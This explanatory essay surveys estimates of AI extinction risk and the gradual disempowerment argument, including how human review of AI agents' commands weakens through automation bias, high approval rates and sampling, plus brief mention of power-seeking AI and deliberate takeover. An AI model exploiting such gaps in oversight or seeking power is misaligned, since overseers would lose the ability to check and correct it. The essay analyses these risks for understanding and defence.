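Informed people's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differ by a factor of thousands. Yann LeCun has called it less likely than extinction from an asteroid. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, in 2024 put the chance within 30 years at 10% to 20%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

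These figures are answers to different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds superintelligence, while the tournament's forecasters had to account for the chance that nobody would. Extinction is also narrower than disempowerment, which people could survive. Even Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6% when told to assume that AI matched human abilities by 2070.

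Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI can depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. Another group of respondents, asked about the same outcome specifically from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Many of these researchers probably had no settled number in mind.

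Discussion hasn't brought the sides much closer. Carlsmith changed his view only a little after reading the superforecasters' reasons, though their numbers and the lack of any sign that markets expect explosive growth from AI made him somewhat more sceptical of his own estimates. One participant in the 2022 tournament commented on Carlsmith's article that there had been hardly any debate in their group. The superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's premises in May 2023, before AI agents had broken into another company or sped up a laboratory's research, so their low figures for the fourth and fifth premises don't reflect either development.

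## Losing control gradually by handing over decisions

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that seek power, but people could also lose control by giving it away. A company might let an AI system answer customers' emails, then set prices, then choose suppliers. Each step could save money, and the system could end up running the company without anyone having decided that it should. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if enough companies, governments and individuals made choices like these, people could permanently lose their influence over society, even if no AI system tried to take power.

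### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, spending and cooperation.
2. AI could do most of what people now do for them, so they would need people much less.
3. Companies and countries that keep people in charge would lose out to rivals that hand over more to AI.
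4. When people lose influence in one area, they become weaker in the others.
5. Therefore, people could gradually lose influence over all three, perhaps for good.

Businesses currently serve people because people have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of it for over a century.

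Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on people's pay and spending, a general strike that halved both would cost it 45% of its revenue. If AI companies paid 90% of the revenue and people paid 10%, the same strike would cost it only 5%. A government that wants to crush a protest also needs police who will obey, but automated forces wouldn't refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

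Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway earns a great deal from oil but is still very democratic. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so strong institutions may survive when a government needs its citizens less. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, and there has not yet been a society that didn't.

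The argument about culture is that the spread of very harmful ideas used to be limited because it depended on living people. AI systems could write and spread such ideas without that limit. An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, the text entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, though, and people did most of the sharing.

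Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval may be slower than its rivals, and it pays taxes and minimum wages for its staff but not for its software. People's expectations about AI add to the pressure. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation has less reason to learn a language, and the resulting shortage of translators gives companies another reason to use AI.

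A remedy in one area can weaken people in another. If wages disappeared, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. This could all happen without any AI scheming against people, because companies already want profit and countries already want strength.

People might not notice at first that they are losing control, because they could be getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to use 90 of them. If AI raises output to 1,000 units and people decide how to use 200, they are more than twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can't meet their basic needs, for example because data centres have pushed the price of land and electricity beyond what they can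 pay.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates three losses that the word "disempowerment" can cover:

- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they have agreed to it and benefit from it.
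- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

One of these can happen without the others. In the example of the growing economy, people lose most of their say over what it produces but live better than before. An automated system that wrongly denies housing to a family can ruin their lives even in a country whose voters still control the government.

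Bales writes mainly about a deliberate takeover, and he concludes that the most radical disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI. He notes that many systems with narrow goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people even if none of them aimed to, but he doesn't pursue that possibility. Gradual disempowerment would mostly involve disenfranchisement, with incapacitation as the worst outcome. It is less clearly a form of domination, because people would have agreed to each handover. But their agreement may not make the resulting power legitimate if their only alternative was bankruptcy.

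### How oversight weakens

A company that delegates work to AI will find it hard to keep a promise that a person will check it. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person has to handle the hardest moments of the job with little practice at the rest of it. People also struggle to pay close attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. As a result, an operator may be less prepared for a rare failure when the automation works better.

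Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over other evidence, makes checking even less reliable. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to assess, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

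There is now similar evidence about AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. The software vendor Hyrax describes a more worrying test, in which people reviewing an agent's commands for Anthropic stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, stopped 89%.

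Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier by default on most of its plans, so an independent test would be valuable. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But if the figures are even roughly right, letting software do the checking was safer. Gradual disempowerment would consist largely of choices like this, each sensible by itself.

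People seem to supervise AI agents better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. An agent that asks once about its plan may therefore get more useful supervision than one that asks 50 times about its steps, as long as the plan mentions whatever the user would object to.

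Experienced users also supervise differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an Anthropic study from early 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. An unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure above 40% for people who have used it at least 750 times. It also reports that the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* explains that experienced users step in when something looks unusual. So they are still paying attention, but this kind of supervision misses harmful actions that look ordinary.

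Even attentive reviewers may not have time to check every action. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, checking them all takes about 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. Most companies would therefore check a sample. Two reviewers working eight hours each could cover 1,920 actions, or 19%. If they recognised 13.6% of the dangerous actions they reviewed, as in Anthropic's test, they would have about a 2.6% chance of stopping any particular dangerous action.

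Sampling works much better for faults that recur. If the agents made the same dangerous mistake 50 times a day, and each instance had an independent 2.6% chance of discovery, the reviewers would have a 73% chance of catching at least one on the first day. They could then fix the cause. To catch a single action that does lasting damage, the company would do better to check every action of the riskiest kinds, such as large payments.

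The share of the agents' work that people check can also shrink without anyone deciding to be less careful. If the work doubles every year and the company keeps its two reviewers, they will check less than 5% of it after two years. A company that checked everything would have to pay at least eight more reviewers than this one from the start. Stix and colleagues expect this kind of economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI systems wider permissions in more important settings.

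### What the adoption figures show

Programmers are delegating more work to agents. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. Teams at several companies, including Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, let agents work in auto mode by default. Anthropic says business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

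All of these figures come from a company that sells agents, and they concern programming. The study that The Decoder covered found few agents in other kinds of work in early 2026. The figures also measure how much people use agents, which doesn't show whether people have lost influence. A programmer who gives an agent 20 hours of work a week may have more control over her software than before, because she can build things she couldn't build alone, but she has lost some control if she no longer understands the code well enough to reject a bad change.

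The time people leave agents working alone is slightly more informative. According to jc-aiwiki, the longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic thinks its models could already handle more independence than users give them. If so, that is some evidence against the idea that people hand over whatever a machine can do.

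Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. Individual conversations may also give an early sign. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in people's real use of language models, describes how small losses of control could contribute to a larger one. If people working with AI produce work faster, it could displace what people do alone, even if it reflects human values less. The larger loss would be more permanent than the harm from one bad conversation and much harder to avoid.

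### Owners and voters

People would still own companies and vote even if nobody needed their work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, points out that the income workers lost would go to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%.

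According to this objection, people's ownership and votes might be enough to keep institutions serving them, even if institutions no longer need their labour. The notes also give a reason to doubt that competition would be as fierce as the argument requires. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and the few dozen people who run them could agree to hold back if trustworthy AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose control.

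One reply is that legal power can outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how much it collects or what it spends. But British kings lost their power through open conflict rather than quiet delegation. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him. Their history shows that legal power can become empty, but it is poor evidence that this would happen peacefully.

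Ownership is also less secure than it looks. England's landowners started out far richer than industrialists but lost influence to them during the industrial revolution. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. People who couldn't work and lived entirely on shares would have nothing to fall back on if they lost them, whereas most people who lose their savings today can earn more.

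The objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it offers much less reassurance to most people, because only a small fraction of them own enough capital to live on. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and instead expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few people. Its rough guess is that, if developers can reliably align AI, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But a person with no shares and a vote that no longer mattered would be disempowered whether everyone lost power or a few people kept it.

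According to the notes, handing over decisions may not be bad at all. People are often selfish or incompetent, and an AI system that served their interests well might get them more of what they want. This is plausible when the task is to spot dangerous commands, because everyone agrees on what the system should do. But people disagree about what a system used in government should do, and one that served a ministry faithfully might help it avoid scrutiny from voters.

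### Comparative advantage

Economists have an old reason to expect people to keep working even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or handle 20 phone calls, while a person can write one report or handle four calls. If the person spends an hour on calls, that frees 12 minutes of the system's time, enough for 20 more reports. The person has a comparative advantage in calls, so hiring them is worthwhile even though the system is five times as fast at calls. This counts against the premise that AI would remove the need for people's work.

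The reasoning is correct as long as AI time is scarce, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. The employer will pay the person no more per hour than 12 minutes of AI time costs. If AI time costs $100 an hour, the person can earn at most $20 an hour. If the price of AI time falls to $5, that limit falls to $1. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise at first as machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do every task.

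People might still earn good money in jobs where customers want a person, such as nursing or live theatre. But the argument only requires companies and governments to need people much less than they do now. A workforce earning $1 an hour, for example, would have little power to strike.

### Taking decisions back

Handing over a decision is only permanent if people can't take it back. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and no realistic way to restore it, so depending on AI isn't enough. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem, and better AI to help them solve it. A reader can therefore accept the argument's premises and still doubt its conclusion that people would lose control for good.

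In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who notice what is happening and resist it. He borrows a historian's image of technology as an open door, which people can choose not to walk through. His argument challenges the premise that losses reinforce one another, because a loss in one area could provoke a backlash in the next.

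Recent events give him some support. Klarna began hiring people again after relying too heavily on AI for customer service. By late October 2026, several US banks had blocked outside AI agents from customers' accounts. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone. In each case, somebody with authority noticed a problem and reduced the AI's role. But the problems were easy to see, and Klarna could still find people who knew how to do the work.

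Resistance might not go smoothly either. Jedlička expects that the mere prospect of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists political instability as a possible result of mass unemployment. A country that resisted alone could also fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might then be the ones where people have the least influence.

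Small losses of control are harder to reverse because people may not notice them in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control could slip away so subtly that no one would notice until people had given up their authority. Meanwhile, the skills needed to reverse course disappear. If an insurer hands its claims to AI, stops hiring, and loses 15% of its remaining experienced staff each year, it will have 44% of the original group after five years and 20% after ten.

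The insurer could have its staff handle some claims by hand every month and compare their decisions with the software's, just as a hospital might practise working without its scheduling system. This would cost money even when nothing went wrong, so a company under pressure from cheaper rivals would be tempted to stop.
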